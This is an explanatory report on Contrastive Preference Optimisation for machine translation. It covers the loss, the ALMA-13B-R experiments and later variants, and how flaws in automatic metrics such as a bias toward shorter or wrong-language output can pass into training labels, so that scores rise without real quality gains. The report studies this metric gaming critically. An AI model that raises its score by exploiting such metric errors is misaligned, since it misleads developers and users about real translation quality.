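# Contrastive Preference Optimisation for Machine Translation and the Risk of Gaming the Metric

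## How are translations scored, and how did the scores become training targets?

Developers now improve machine translation models partly by training them on pairs of translations of the same text, one marked as better than the other. Contrastive Preference Optimisation (CPO) is one such method. It raises the probability of the better translation relative to the worse one, and also trains the model to imitate the better one. Training takes thousands of pairs, so developers usually mark them with a metric, a program that gives each translation a score meant to track human judgement, rather than asking people to do it. If the metric has faults, the model may learn those too, and its scores may then rise faster than its translations improve. How far this happens with CPO is still unsettled.

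In this report, the source is the text to translate, a candidate is a system's translation of it, and a reference is a human translation used as the standard of comparison. An arrow shows the direction of translation, so en→de is English into German, en→xx is English into any other language, and xx→en is any other language into English. Systems and metrics can both do well in one direction and badly in the other.

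### Counting words and predicting ratings

The oldest metrics still in wide use are lexical, meaning that they count overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that a candidate and the reference have in common, and chrF counts runs of characters. For example, the German sentence "Der Zug hatte wegen des Sturms zwei Stunden Verspätung" might have the reference "The train was two hours late because of the storm". "Owing to the storm, the train ran two hours behind schedule" is an equally good translation, but it shares no run of three words with the reference. BLEU scores it far lower than "The train was two hours early because of the storm", which differs from the reference by only one word but reverses the meaning.

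Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *COMET* that good systems make this problem worse, because their translations stray further from word-for-word rendering. But in *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) still described BLEU as the most widely used metric in the field.

COMET is a neural metric, which means a trained neural network computes the score. Rei and colleagues built it on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in many languages. XLM-RoBERTa turns the source, the candidate and the reference each into a long list of numbers. COMET multiplies and subtracts these lists element by element to highlight how the candidate differs from the other two texts, and a small network turns the result into one score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this score and the one a human annotator gave the same translation. Another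 version learns from pairs of translations. Its training moves the list for the translation that people rated higher closer to the lists for the source and reference, and moves the list for the other translation further away.

The gain over word counting was large, but many errors remained. The test used pairs of translations whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100, so the better one should have been fairly obvious. For en→de, the correlations that Rei and colleagues report imply that BLEU ordered about 62% of the pairs correctly and the pair-trained COMET about 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Metrics have improved since 2020, but they still make mistakes on single sentences.

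A reference-free metric, also called a quality estimation (QE) metric, scores a candidate translation using only the source text, without a human reference translation. CometKiwi is the best-known example. Such metrics are useful to developers because they can score any output on any text without anyone first paying a translator. Some later metrics work with or without a reference. xCOMET, for example, accepts the source, the reference or both, and also marks the words it classifies as errors.

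All these networks learn from human ratings, and most of the public ratings come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs competitions called shared tasks, in which teams translate a common test set and people judge the results. For its 2026 task on evaluation, WMT (2026) pointed entrants to judgements going back to 2008 as training data. Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET on about a million ratings, largely from WMT, and then on 176,000 annotations that were more detailed. Critical errors are rare in the real data, so they had to add artificial ones, such as a translation swapped for a random sentence. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, also fine-tuned a multilingual language model on public WMT data to make the 2025 version of MetricX, Google's rival family of metrics.

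So two metrics from competing laboratories may well have learned from the same annotators judging the same systems. Both are likely to miss whatever those annotators overlooked or never judged. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* and report a correlation of 0.75 between the scores that COMET and BLEURT, another neural metric, give to individual translations. The agreement is a problem only where human judgement does not account for it, since two perfect metrics would also correlate perfectly. The correlation alone does not show how much of the agreement is of this kind.

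### What human judges do

Human judgement is the standard for scoring translations, and it comes in several forms. In direct assessment, an annotator scores a translation from 0 to 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is more detailed. Professional translators mark each error, name its type and grade its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. The version built into xCOMET starts at 25 points and subtracts 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 10 for a critical one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 18/25, or 0.72.

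Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise in which annotators mark minor and major errors without classifying them by type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. It has become WMT's usual method. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems. Professional annotators used MQM for two of the language pairs judged by people and ESA for the rest.

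Human scores are noisy, however carefully people collect them. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese output, showing them one to four translations of the same text at once. Showing three worked best, and cut the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. (A segment is the unit that gets a score, which was a sentence in older test sets and is usually a paragraph now.) Even so, two annotators scoring the same translation differed by 17 points on average. The three best entries in that setting, one of them a human translation, had average scores within two points of each other.

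Those two facts are compatible because averaging over many segments cancels much of the disagreement. The same is true of metrics, so researchers test them at two levels. In a system-level test, they average a metric's scores for each system over a full test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. In a segment-level test, they check whether it rates individual translations correctly. A metric that does well on one test may not do well on the other. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at ranking systems, but older reference-based metrics beat them on single segments.

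Preference training depends on how well a metric scores individual segments. Gehrmann (2025) observes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that these methods learn from the difference in score between two outputs for the same input, so a metric's success at ranking whole systems is little assurance that it suits training. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared three reference-free metrics with human scores from WMT25 and found that they ordered pairs of translations as people had in only 56 to 58% of cases. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human scores, since many of the translations were close in quality and no metric can predict an annotator's arbitrary choice between them. Even so, a developer who builds training pairs from such scores will get some wrong labels.

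### From measuring systems to shaping them

Researchers have trained neural translation models directly on metrics for about a decade. Translation models ordinarily learn to predict the next word of a human translation, but researchers evaluate them with metrics such as BLEU, so training on BLEU itself seemed a natural way to close the gap. According to Gehrmann, researchers did this around 2016 with reinforcement learning and a related method, minimum risk training, in which the model samples translations, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some models trained this way on word overlap produced disfluent text that scored well. Researchers reduced this problem by mixing ordinary imitation of human translations back into the training, and metrics that compare meanings instead of words reduced it further. One such metric, BLEURT, appeared in 2020,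 went through WMT's tests the same year, and was a training reward by 2021.

Developers now use metrics at nearly every stage of building a translation system, starting with data filtering. They score a large stock of existing translations and keep the best for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the translations it is given. Pombal and colleagues tried this on a small language model, each time using one metric to select 80,000 of 10 million examples. On English into Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi or MetricX beat a random sample on most of the metrics they checked. Each of these two filters beat the other when its own metric was used for scoring. The CometKiwi-filtered model won 72.99 to 72.08 on CometKiwi, and the MetricX-filtered model won 2.44 to 2.59 on the reference-free MetricX, which counts errors, so lower is better.

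Reranking uses a metric to choose among translations without changing the model. The system produces several candidates for each source text, the metric scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also chooses from a pool, but it scores each candidate using the others as references and outputs the one with the highest average score. The reasoning is that good translations tend to resemble each other more than bad ones do. Human judges have repeatedly preferred MBR output to the model's ordinary output, so choosing translations with a metric can improve their quality, even if it makes that metric less reliable for evaluating them.

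Preference training, the family of methods that includes CPO, moves the choice between candidate translations into the model's weights. A metric scores two or more candidates for a source text, a high-scoring one is labelled "chosen" and a lower-scoring one "rejected", and training shifts probability from the rejected translation to the chosen one. Another example is Direct Quality Optimization, which WMT's 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describe as using a quality estimation model as a stand-in for human preferences. The metric is no longer needed after training, but its influence remains in the weights.

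In reinforcement learning, the model writes new translations during training, the metric scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch, and the process repeats. The model can drift towards translations unlike anything in the starting data, and the metric has to score those too. When preference pairs are prepared in advance, the metric influences training only through translations generated beforehand.

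Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both influences a system's output and evaluates it. Interference is direct when the metric picks the final output, as in reranking and MBR decoding, and indirect when it affects the training data or process, as in CPO. They expect direct interference to distort evaluation more, and in their experiments MBR decoding did distort it more than data filtering. They did not test preference training, so where it falls between the two is a guess.

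### Why selection weakens a metric

These procedures share a problem that economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A metric's score reflects the quality of a translation plus some error. Over ordinary outputs the errors partly cancel, so the average score is informative. But when only the highest-scoring of twenty candidates is kept, it is selected partly because it is good and partly because the metric overrated it. The closer the candidates are in real quality, the more the selection depends on the metric's errors. This can happen without any bad intent or cleverness in the model. Metric gaming is a rise in a metric's score without a matching rise in quality as people judge it. Showing it therefore requires human judgement, or other evidence of quality that does not share the metric's errors.

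Kanojia and colleagues used metrics to choose among finished translations, with no training involved. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts and scored every candidate with MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET. Over the whole pool, the three metrics agreed closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, but mostly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. Among the translations that people had rated best in the WMT25 data, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Some decline is unavoidable when nearly all the translations in a group are good, and these figures compare translations of different paragraphs, not alternative translations of the same one. But MetricX's correlation stayed much higher on the same material, so the narrow range of quality cannot be the whole explanation.

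When Kanojia and colleagues used MetricX and CometKiwi together to choose translations, about 145 of the chosen documents were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, mostly fluent Russian. A Kazakh reader would have rejected these immediately, but the metrics ranked them above correct translations. The margins were small, since excluding the wrong language entirely worsened the score by about 0.05 points on MetricX's 25-point scale. A simple language-identification program fixed this by checking the output language, which all three metrics had failed to do.

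WMT's organisers have also grown wary of automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked systems by these metrics and warned that the ranking might favour systems that use quality estimation or MBR decoding to choose their output. For the following year, WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary ranking and would no longer use automatic scores to decide which systems human judges evaluate, except to exclude obviously broken ones.

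## How does Contrastive Preference Optimisation train a translation model?

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduced CPO to improve ALMA, a translation model built on Meta's Llama 2. ALMA has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it performed slightly worse than GPT-4 and the winning WMT entries. Xu and colleagues doubted that more supervised fine-tuning would close the gap. A model trained to imitate translations is unlikely to surpass them, and even professional translators make mistakes. Imitation also gives the model no examples of what to avoid, such as a fluent translation that leaves out a clause.

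Xu and colleagues' evidence for flawed human translations came from two large reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL (a 10-billion-parameter version of CometKiwi) and a version of xCOMET of the same size. They used these to score the human translations in FLORES-200, a collection of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages, alongside the output of ALMA and GPT-4. ALMA had already trained on part of FLORES-200. For translation into English, the human text averaged 85.31 on KIWI-XXL, ALMA 88.33 and GPT-4 89.21, and ALMA scored higher than the human text on 73% of sentences. For translation out of English, the human text had the highest average at 87.85, against 87.30 for GPT-4 and 85.62 for ALMA, though ALMA still scored higher than the human text on 42% of sentences.

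The into-English result is weaker evidence than it looks. All the languages in FLORES-200 share the same English source sentences, as Xu, Murray and colleagues note in *X-ALMA* (2024), so in these tests the reference is the original text and the source is a translation of it. As an example of a flawed reference, Xu and colleagues give the English sentence "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which they fault for not spelling out the abbreviation. The Chinese version says that Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council for the fifth time, and ALMA and GPT-4 both translate it that way. But Martelly was Haiti's president, and the English refers to the fifth council of his presidency. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it, and the two models reproduced the mistake. Human translations can be flawed, but translation out of English is a fairer test of them,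 and there they score slightly higher on average.

### Making the preference pairs

The training data came from the same collection. Xu and colleagues took 2,009 sentences for each of ten translation directions, to and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each source sentence had three candidates: the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. They scored all three with KIWI-XXL and xCOMET and averaged the two scores. They used the candidate with the highest average as the chosen translation and the one with the lowest as the rejected translation, and discarded the one in the middle.

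Suppose the average scores are 92 for GPT-4's translation, 90 for ALMA's and 87 for the human's. GPT-4's becomes the chosen translation and the human's the rejected one. The labels would be the same if the averages were 92.0, 91.9 and 91.8. The scores aren't used later in training, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

For German, the chosen translation came from ALMA in 46% of cases, from GPT-4 in 37% and from the human reference in 17%. The human share was highest for Czech, at 27%. ALMA's share ranged from 31% for Russian to 46% for German, so in a large minority of pairs, training made ALMA more likely to repeat its own translation. The rejected translations were often good too, because Xu and colleagues wanted to teach the model to avoid small faults rather than obvious failures.

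They also added roughly 2,000 English sentences for which people had compared a Google translation with one by GPT-4, but only in German and Chinese. The annotators called 23% of these comparisons a tie. Including this data barely changed the results. For translation out of English, the average KIWI-XXL score was 85.74 with it and 85.75 without it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the ties and the annotators' biases made the human labels uninformative. But they measured the effect with metrics, so the labels may have improved something the metrics do not measure. Even with the human labels included, the two metrics supplied nearly all the preferences in the training set.

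### From DPO to the CPO loss

CPO modifies Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to replace, a reward model scores the outputs, and training raises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Researchers call this copy the reference model, which is unrelated to a reference translation. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

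Write P(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a translation y of some source, P₀(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The model that does best on this objective satisfies

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each source that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β log(P(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z

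The next step is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It says that people prefer translation c to translation r with probability σ(R(c) − R(r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Z is the same for both translations, so it cancels. With c as the chosen translation and r as the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of this probability:

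DPO loss = −log σ( β log[P(c)/P₀(c)] − β log[P(r)/P₀(r)] )

The DPO loss falls when the chosen translation's probability grows by a larger factor from its starting value than the rejected translation's does. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model.

It does have to run the reference model on every pair, which doubles the memory and the computation. Xu and colleagues removed this cost by replacing the reference model with a uniform one, which gives every text the same probability. Its two terms then cancel, leaving

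Preference loss = −log σ( β log P(c) − β log P(r) )

The paper justifies the replacement with a theorem that the DPO loss plus a constant never exceeds this preference loss, so lowering the preference loss also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. But the theorem uses an ideal reference model that already matches the preferred data perfectly, whereas ordinary DPO uses the model before training. The proof takes a perfect match to mean that the reference model gives each chosen translation a probability of 1.

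To prove this, let a be P(c)^β, let b be P(r)^β, and let k be the ideal model's probability for the rejected translation, also raised to the power β. The DPO loss is log((ak + b)/(ak)). Adding the constant log k gives log((ak + b)/a). Since k is at most 1, this is no larger than log((a + b)/a), which is the preference loss.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption is hard to take literally. If the ideal model gives the chosen translation a probability of 1, the rejected one has a probability of 0, so k is 0 and the constant is minus infinity. A softer assumption would avoid the infinity, but it would still tie CPO to a form of DPO that nobody can run, because the ideal model is unknown. The argument for CPO therefore has to rest mainly on how well it works in practice.

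Xu and colleagues then added the imitation term. They began with a requirement that the trained model stay close to the ideal one, again in terms of KL divergence. Under the same assumption of probability 1, this reduces to −log P(c), the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen translation. The complete loss, averaged over all pairs, is

CPO loss = −log σ( β log P(c) − β log P(r) ) − log P(c)

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives the same formula with an adjustable weight on the imitation term. Xu and colleagues set that weight to 1.

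### What the loss does to one pair

The gradient of a loss gives the direction and size of the change that a training step makes. For the preference term, it is the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO, with the reference model taken out:

−β × σ( β log P(r) − β log P(c) ) × [ ∇log P(c) − ∇log P(r) ]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen translation and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight that is close to 1 when the model gives the rejected translation far more probability, and close to 0 when the chosen one is far ahead, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weight could make a language model degenerate. β scales the whole step and also controls how quickly the weight falls as the gap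 widens. The weight never reaches 0, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

Suppose β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, and the model starts with a log-probability of −20 for the chosen translation and −18 for the rejected one. These correspond to tiny probabilities (−20 is about two in a billion) because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference inside σ is 0.1 × (−20 + 18) = −0.2, and the preference loss is 0.80. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −17 and −22, the difference becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The chosen translation has then gone from about one-seventh as likely as the rejected one to about 150 times as likely.

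| | log P(c) | log P(r) | Preference loss | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −17 | −22 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Both fall | −25 | −30 | 0.47 | 25 |

The last row shows why the preference loss is risky on its own. It depends only on the gap, so it can be just as low when both translations become less likely. Here the chosen translation has lost more than 99% of its probability to other outputs, possibly nonsense. The imitation loss penalises this by rising from 20 to 25.

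Models do fail in this way. Xu, Murray and colleagues tested several preference methods on translation from English into six languages, including Finnish, Georgian and Korean. Their fine-tuned model scored 90.1 on COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET. Further training cut the score to 53.6 with DPO and to 16.7 with SimPO, Meng and colleagues' method. When they added an imitation term, DPO scored 90.2 and SimPO scored 89.7.

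At the starting point in the example, the preference term's weight is 0.55. Multiplied by β, this gives a push of 0.055 on the log-probability of each translation, up for the chosen one and down for the rejected one. The imitation term, as written in the formula, pushes the chosen one up with a force of 1, about 18 times as much. But training code often averages the imitation loss over tokens instead of summing it, which would reduce its push to 0.05 for a 20-token translation. The balance between imitation and contrast therefore depends heavily on whether the code averages this loss, which the formula doesn't show.

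The preference term also adds up log-probabilities over the whole translation, so longer texts tend to have lower totals. Meng and colleagues argue that when the chosen text is longer than the rejected one, a loss of this kind forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences so that the chosen text scores higher. In translation, this would happen whenever the rejected candidate is shorter because it leaves something out. SimPO avoids the problem by dividing each total by the number of tokens, but CPO has no such correction.

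### The training run and its scores

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-R from ALMA in a single pass over about 22,000 pairs, 128 at a time, for a total of roughly 170 updates. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a few small matrices to the model and trains only those, leaving the existing weights unchanged. The trained matrices held only 12 million parameters, about 0.1% of the total.

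The table gives its average scores on the WMT'21 test set for Icelandic and the WMT'22 test sets for the other four languages. Higher scores are better.

| System | KIWI-XXL, en→xx | xCOMET, en→xx | KIWI-XXL, xx→en | xCOMET, xx→en |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 81.19 | 87.13 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA before CPO | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
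| ALMA + SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| ALMA + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| ALMA + CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

The CPO model beat every other system on both metrics when translating out of English. When translating into English, it beat the WMT winners and came just behind GPT-4. Fine-tuning on the same chosen translations helped only when translating into English, and DPO made ALMA slightly worse in both directions.

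To judge whether people would notice such gains, Xu and colleagues used a published conversion from metric differences to human agreement, in which a gain of 1.24 points on either metric matches human judgement about 80% of the time. For translation from English, CPO's gains over ALMA were 3.08 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.29 on xCOMET. For translation into English, they were 0.93 and 2.37, so one of the four gains was below 1.24. Using this conversion also assumes that a gain matches human judgement as often for a model trained on that metric as for any other model.

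That is doubtful here, because KIWI-XXL and xCOMET were also used to label the training pairs. Xu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran several checks for bias, including a small human evaluation, but their results still give some reasons for caution. In translation out of English, the CPO model scored more than two points above the human references on KIWI-XXL. Its lead over the WMT winners disappeared (83.34 to 83.41) on KIWI-22, a smaller CometKiwi model that was not used for labelling. On the newer WMT'23 test set, it led the winners by 1.25 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.50 on xCOMET but tied with them on KIWI-22. BLEU fell from 31.87 to 27.03 out of English, which Xu and colleagues attribute to BLEU being poor at judging good systems whose wording varies. The CPO model did beat the original ALMA on KIWI-22, KIWI-XXL and xCOMET, so only the comparison with outside systems depends on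 which of the three is used.

These results are from early 2024, and the GPT-4 in the table is a version from November 2023. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retested ALMA-13B-R on WMT'23 and found it well behind newer models. From English into German, for example, it scored 83.97 on xCOMET, while GPT-4o scored 88.20.

### Which parts matter

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out what produced the gains. Training with only the preference loss or only the imitation loss did worse than training with both. Adding the imitation term to ordinary DPO raised its KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English from 82.07 to 84.74, compared with 85.74 for CPO. Into English, DPO with imitation and CPO scored almost the same, at 82.42 and 82.43. Much of CPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from the imitation term, though training on imitation alone had lowered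 the out-of-English score. The gain appears only when the model has both a good translation to copy and a similar, slightly worse one to avoid.

The quality of the rejected translation also matters. Xu and colleagues kept the chosen translations but replaced each rejected one with a damaged copy of the chosen one, made by randomly deleting and swapping words. The KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13, only slightly above the original ALMA's. A plausible reason is that ALMA would hardly ever produce such scrambled text, so learning to avoid it changes little. When the researchers left out one source of candidates at a time, leaving out ALMA's translations hurt performance most out of English, and leaving out GPT-4's hurt it most into English. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) examined the choice of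 candidates in more detail.

### How others have used and changed CPO

CPO spread quickly in translation, and teams entering WMT's competition used it in both 2024 and 2025. Its advantage over DPO does not carry over to every task. Meng and colleagues compared the two on general chat, using a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had not instruction-trained. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, DPO won 15.1% of length-adjusted comparisons and CPO 9.8%. With the instruction-trained Mistral, DPO still led on AlpacaEval 2, but CPO led on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 22.6% to 16.3%. In translation, *Tower+* (2025) also reports little or no improvement from DPO, and uses instead a weighted variant trained partly on the corrections and preferences of professional linguists.

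Several groups have kept the general approach and changed the loss. Xu, Murray and colleagues, whose lead author also led the CPO work, identified a problem they called over-rejection. The chosen and rejected translations often differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of most of the words in the chosen one. They saw CPO models drift away from the style of the data they were meant to learn from, and sometimes make errors. Their variant, Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), multiplies the rejected translation's log-probability by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is small when the model gives the two translations nearly the same average log-probability per token, and it reaches 1 when the difference is about 0.46. On the six languages mentioned above, CPO had lowered BLEU from 26.5 to 22.2 with COMET-22 almost unchanged,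 whereas ARPO raised BLEU to 27.8 and COMET-22 from 90.1 to 90.6. To avoid bias in the evaluation, they also stopped using metrics to label pairs and instead treated human references and GPT-4o's revisions as the chosen translations and their own model's output as the rejected ones.

In *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for LLM-based MT using Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Vieira, Castaldo and colleagues (2025) likewise used the model's own raw output as the rejected translation. They aimed to adapt a model to a specialised subject by imitating how a human editor corrects a machine's draft. CPO can therefore work without an alignment metric if somebody can supply better translations than the model's own.

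The imitation term can do harm when the supplied translations are worse than the model's own. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, faced this problem at Amazon, where the available data were human corrections to the output of older systems. A newer model translated better than most of those corrections, though the corrections were better in style. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that CPO would do harm here because it raises the probability of the chosen text. They did not test CPO itself, but plain imitation of the corrections raised the share of English-to-Hindi segments that passed all their quality checks by only 1.8 points. Their own loss function tends to lower the probability of both texts, lowers the rejected one more, and keeps the model close to its own earlier output. It raised the share by 14.9 points according to a language model acting as judge and by 13.8 according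 to professional translators, though accuracy fell slightly in both evaluations.

Other researchers have changed how the pairs are selected. In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the CPO recipe relies completely on the metric, since it treats a tiny difference in score like a large one. They sampled 64 translations of each source from a smaller, 7-billion-parameter ALMA and chose the one with the highest metric score. For the rejected translation, they looked for a large gap in metric score combined with a high probability under the current model. In one version, they multiply the score gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 50 and add the rejected translation's log-probability minus the chosen one's. A candidate that scores 0.10 lower but has a log-probability 2 higher gets 5 + 2 = 7. One that scores 0.12 lower but has a log-probability already 6 lower gets 6 − 6 = 0, because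 the model has little left to learn from it. Cui and colleagues trained with DPO plus an imitation term. Their pairs raised the model's score on a mid-sized CometKiwi from 0.7306 to 0.7462, compared with 0.7371 for the original CPO pairs. That CometKiwi had helped to select the new pairs, but they also led to a higher score on COMET-22, which had not been used to select them (0.8618 against 0.8581).

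Wang and colleagues kept the CPO loss but changed how candidate translations were scored and paired. They had found that KIWI-XXL often overrates fluent translations that omit or invent part of the content, so they had a language model grade how completely each candidate matched its source. They then multiplied the candidate's KIWI-XXL score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the grade. They also drew four pairs from the eight candidates for each source instead of using only the best and worst. On WMT'23, GemmaX2, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, started with an xCOMET score of 87.16. Fine-tuning on top-ranked translations raised it to 87.79, ordinary CPO with KIWI-XXL labels to 88.59, and the modified method to 89.67.

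## How can a metric's errors pass into the model?

CPO uses a metric to label its training pairs, but the loss contains no scores and the finished model translates without the metric. An error in the metric can therefore affect the model only by changing which translation is labelled as chosen and which as rejected. The model can learn from errors that change many labels in the same direction, but errors that change labels haphazardly have little effect.

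### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal and colleagues define metric interference formally. In an ordinary evaluation,

score = M(x, h(x), r)

where M is the metric, x the source, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference translation, which a reference-free metric ignores. The translation doesn't depend on M, since the system would have produced the same text if the metric had never existed. Under interference this is no longer true:

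score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Here M′ is a metric that influenced the translation. It may be M itself, or a different metric whose scores agree with M's for reasons other than quality.

When the interference is direct, as in MBR decoding, the metric picks the output itself. When it is indirect, as in CPO, the metric acts only through the model's weights, written θ:

score = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

The original CPO experiment used KIWI-XXL and xCOMET both to label the preference pairs and to produce the main results, so M and M′ were the same. The notation shows that the score depends on the metric twice, but not how much this inflates the score.

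### From one wrong label to a habit

One way to study the inflation is to split a score into quality and bias. Quality is the average rating that many careful human judges would give, and bias is whatever the metric adds or subtracts. Here is an invented example with the three candidates of the CPO recipe:

| Candidate | Quality | Bias | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 90 | −3 | 87 |
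| GPT-4 | 89 | +1 | 90 |
| Base model | 86 | +2 | 88 |

GPT-4's translation scores highest and becomes the chosen one. The human reference is the best of the three, but it scores lowest and becomes the rejected one. The base model's translation, which is the worst, is not used. A perfect metric would have made the reference the chosen translation and the base model's the rejected one.

A metric ranks two translations in the wrong order when its bias favours the worse one by more than the difference in quality. GPT-4's translation is one point worse than the reference, but the metric's bias favours it by four points, so it scores three points higher. When the candidates are all good, as the CPO recipe intends, a small bias is enough to decide which one is labelled as preferred.

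A wrong label doesn't necessarily make the model worse. If the base model learned to translate just like GPT-4, its quality would rise by three points, from 86 to 89, but its metric score would rise by only two, from 88 to 90. The metric would understate the improvement. Gaming occurs only if training increases the bias. Suppose instead that two candidates both have a quality of 86, but one has a bias of +2 and the other +5. If the base model learned to write like the second, its metric score would rise by three points without any improvement in quality.

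If a metric underrates every translation of a difficult source by the same amount, the error doesn't affect the labels, because each pair compares translations of the same source. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that reference-free metrics penalised translations more heavily as the source passage grew longer, even with quality held constant. That error largely cancels within a pair. But the study also found a bias towards shorter translations of the same source, which can decide which translation is chosen. When two human raters had judged a shorter and a longer translation equally good, CometKiwi scored the shorter one higher in 60.4% of cases for translation into English and 50.4% out of English. The figures were 51.9% and 56.4% for MetricX-24, and 53.5% and 52.4% for xCOMET.

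Suppose a developer has 2,000 pairs of equally good translations that differ in length. A metric with purely random errors would score the shorter translation higher in about 1,000 pairs, typically give or take 22, so the pushes towards shorter and longer text would nearly cancel. At CometKiwi's rate of 60.4%, the shorter translation would score higher in 1,208 pairs and the longer one in 792, so 416 more pairs would push the model towards shorter text than towards longer text. Nothing in the data marks this preference as a quirk of the metric, so the model may learn to write shorter translations of everything.

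The signal for quality may be no stronger. If a metric ordered 57% of pairs as people do, which is the middle of the range Kanojia and colleagues found, 2,000 pairs would include 1,140 correct labels and 860 wrong ones, a surplus of 280. A bias that looks modest can therefore compete with the quality the metric is supposed to measure. This doesn't show that CPO teaches brevity more effectively than accuracy, because the two studies used different texts and noise in the human scores lowers the measured agreement with people.

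Random errors still do some harm, since each wrong label cancels a right one. A model can also learn chance patterns in a small sample. CPO used only about 2,000 metric-labelled pairs for each translation direction, and Xu, Murray and colleagues warn that so few noisy examples can lead a model to overfit minor differences between the chosen and rejected texts.

### What CPO does with the labels

CPO uses only the order of the scores, which limits the damage from a single greatly overrated translation. In the example, if the metric had given GPT-4's translation 99 instead of 90, the training pair would have been identical. In reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward, such a translation could dominate an update.

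The preference term gives the most weight to pairs where the model strongly favours the rejected translation, which is useful when the label is right. When the metric mislabels a pair that the model had in the right order, the loss penalises the correct ordering, and the more strongly the model favoured the better translation, the more weight the error gets. Suppose the model gives the better translation a log-probability 20 higher than the worse one. With β at 0.1, a correct label gets a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one a weight of 0.88.

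The candidates' origins also matter, because translations from different systems differ in many ways at once, such as word order, formality and punctuation. The metric may have responded to only one of these differences, but the loss acts on the whole text. For example, GPT-4 might get a verb right where the human translator made a mistake, and also spell out an abbreviation that the translator kept. If GPT-4's version is chosen, both the correct verb and the spelled-out abbreviation become more probable. The next pair will involve a different verb but quite possibly another spelled-out abbreviation, so over thousands of pairs GPT-4's style may be easier to learn than its accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 supplied between 35 and 44% of the chosen translations, depending on the language.

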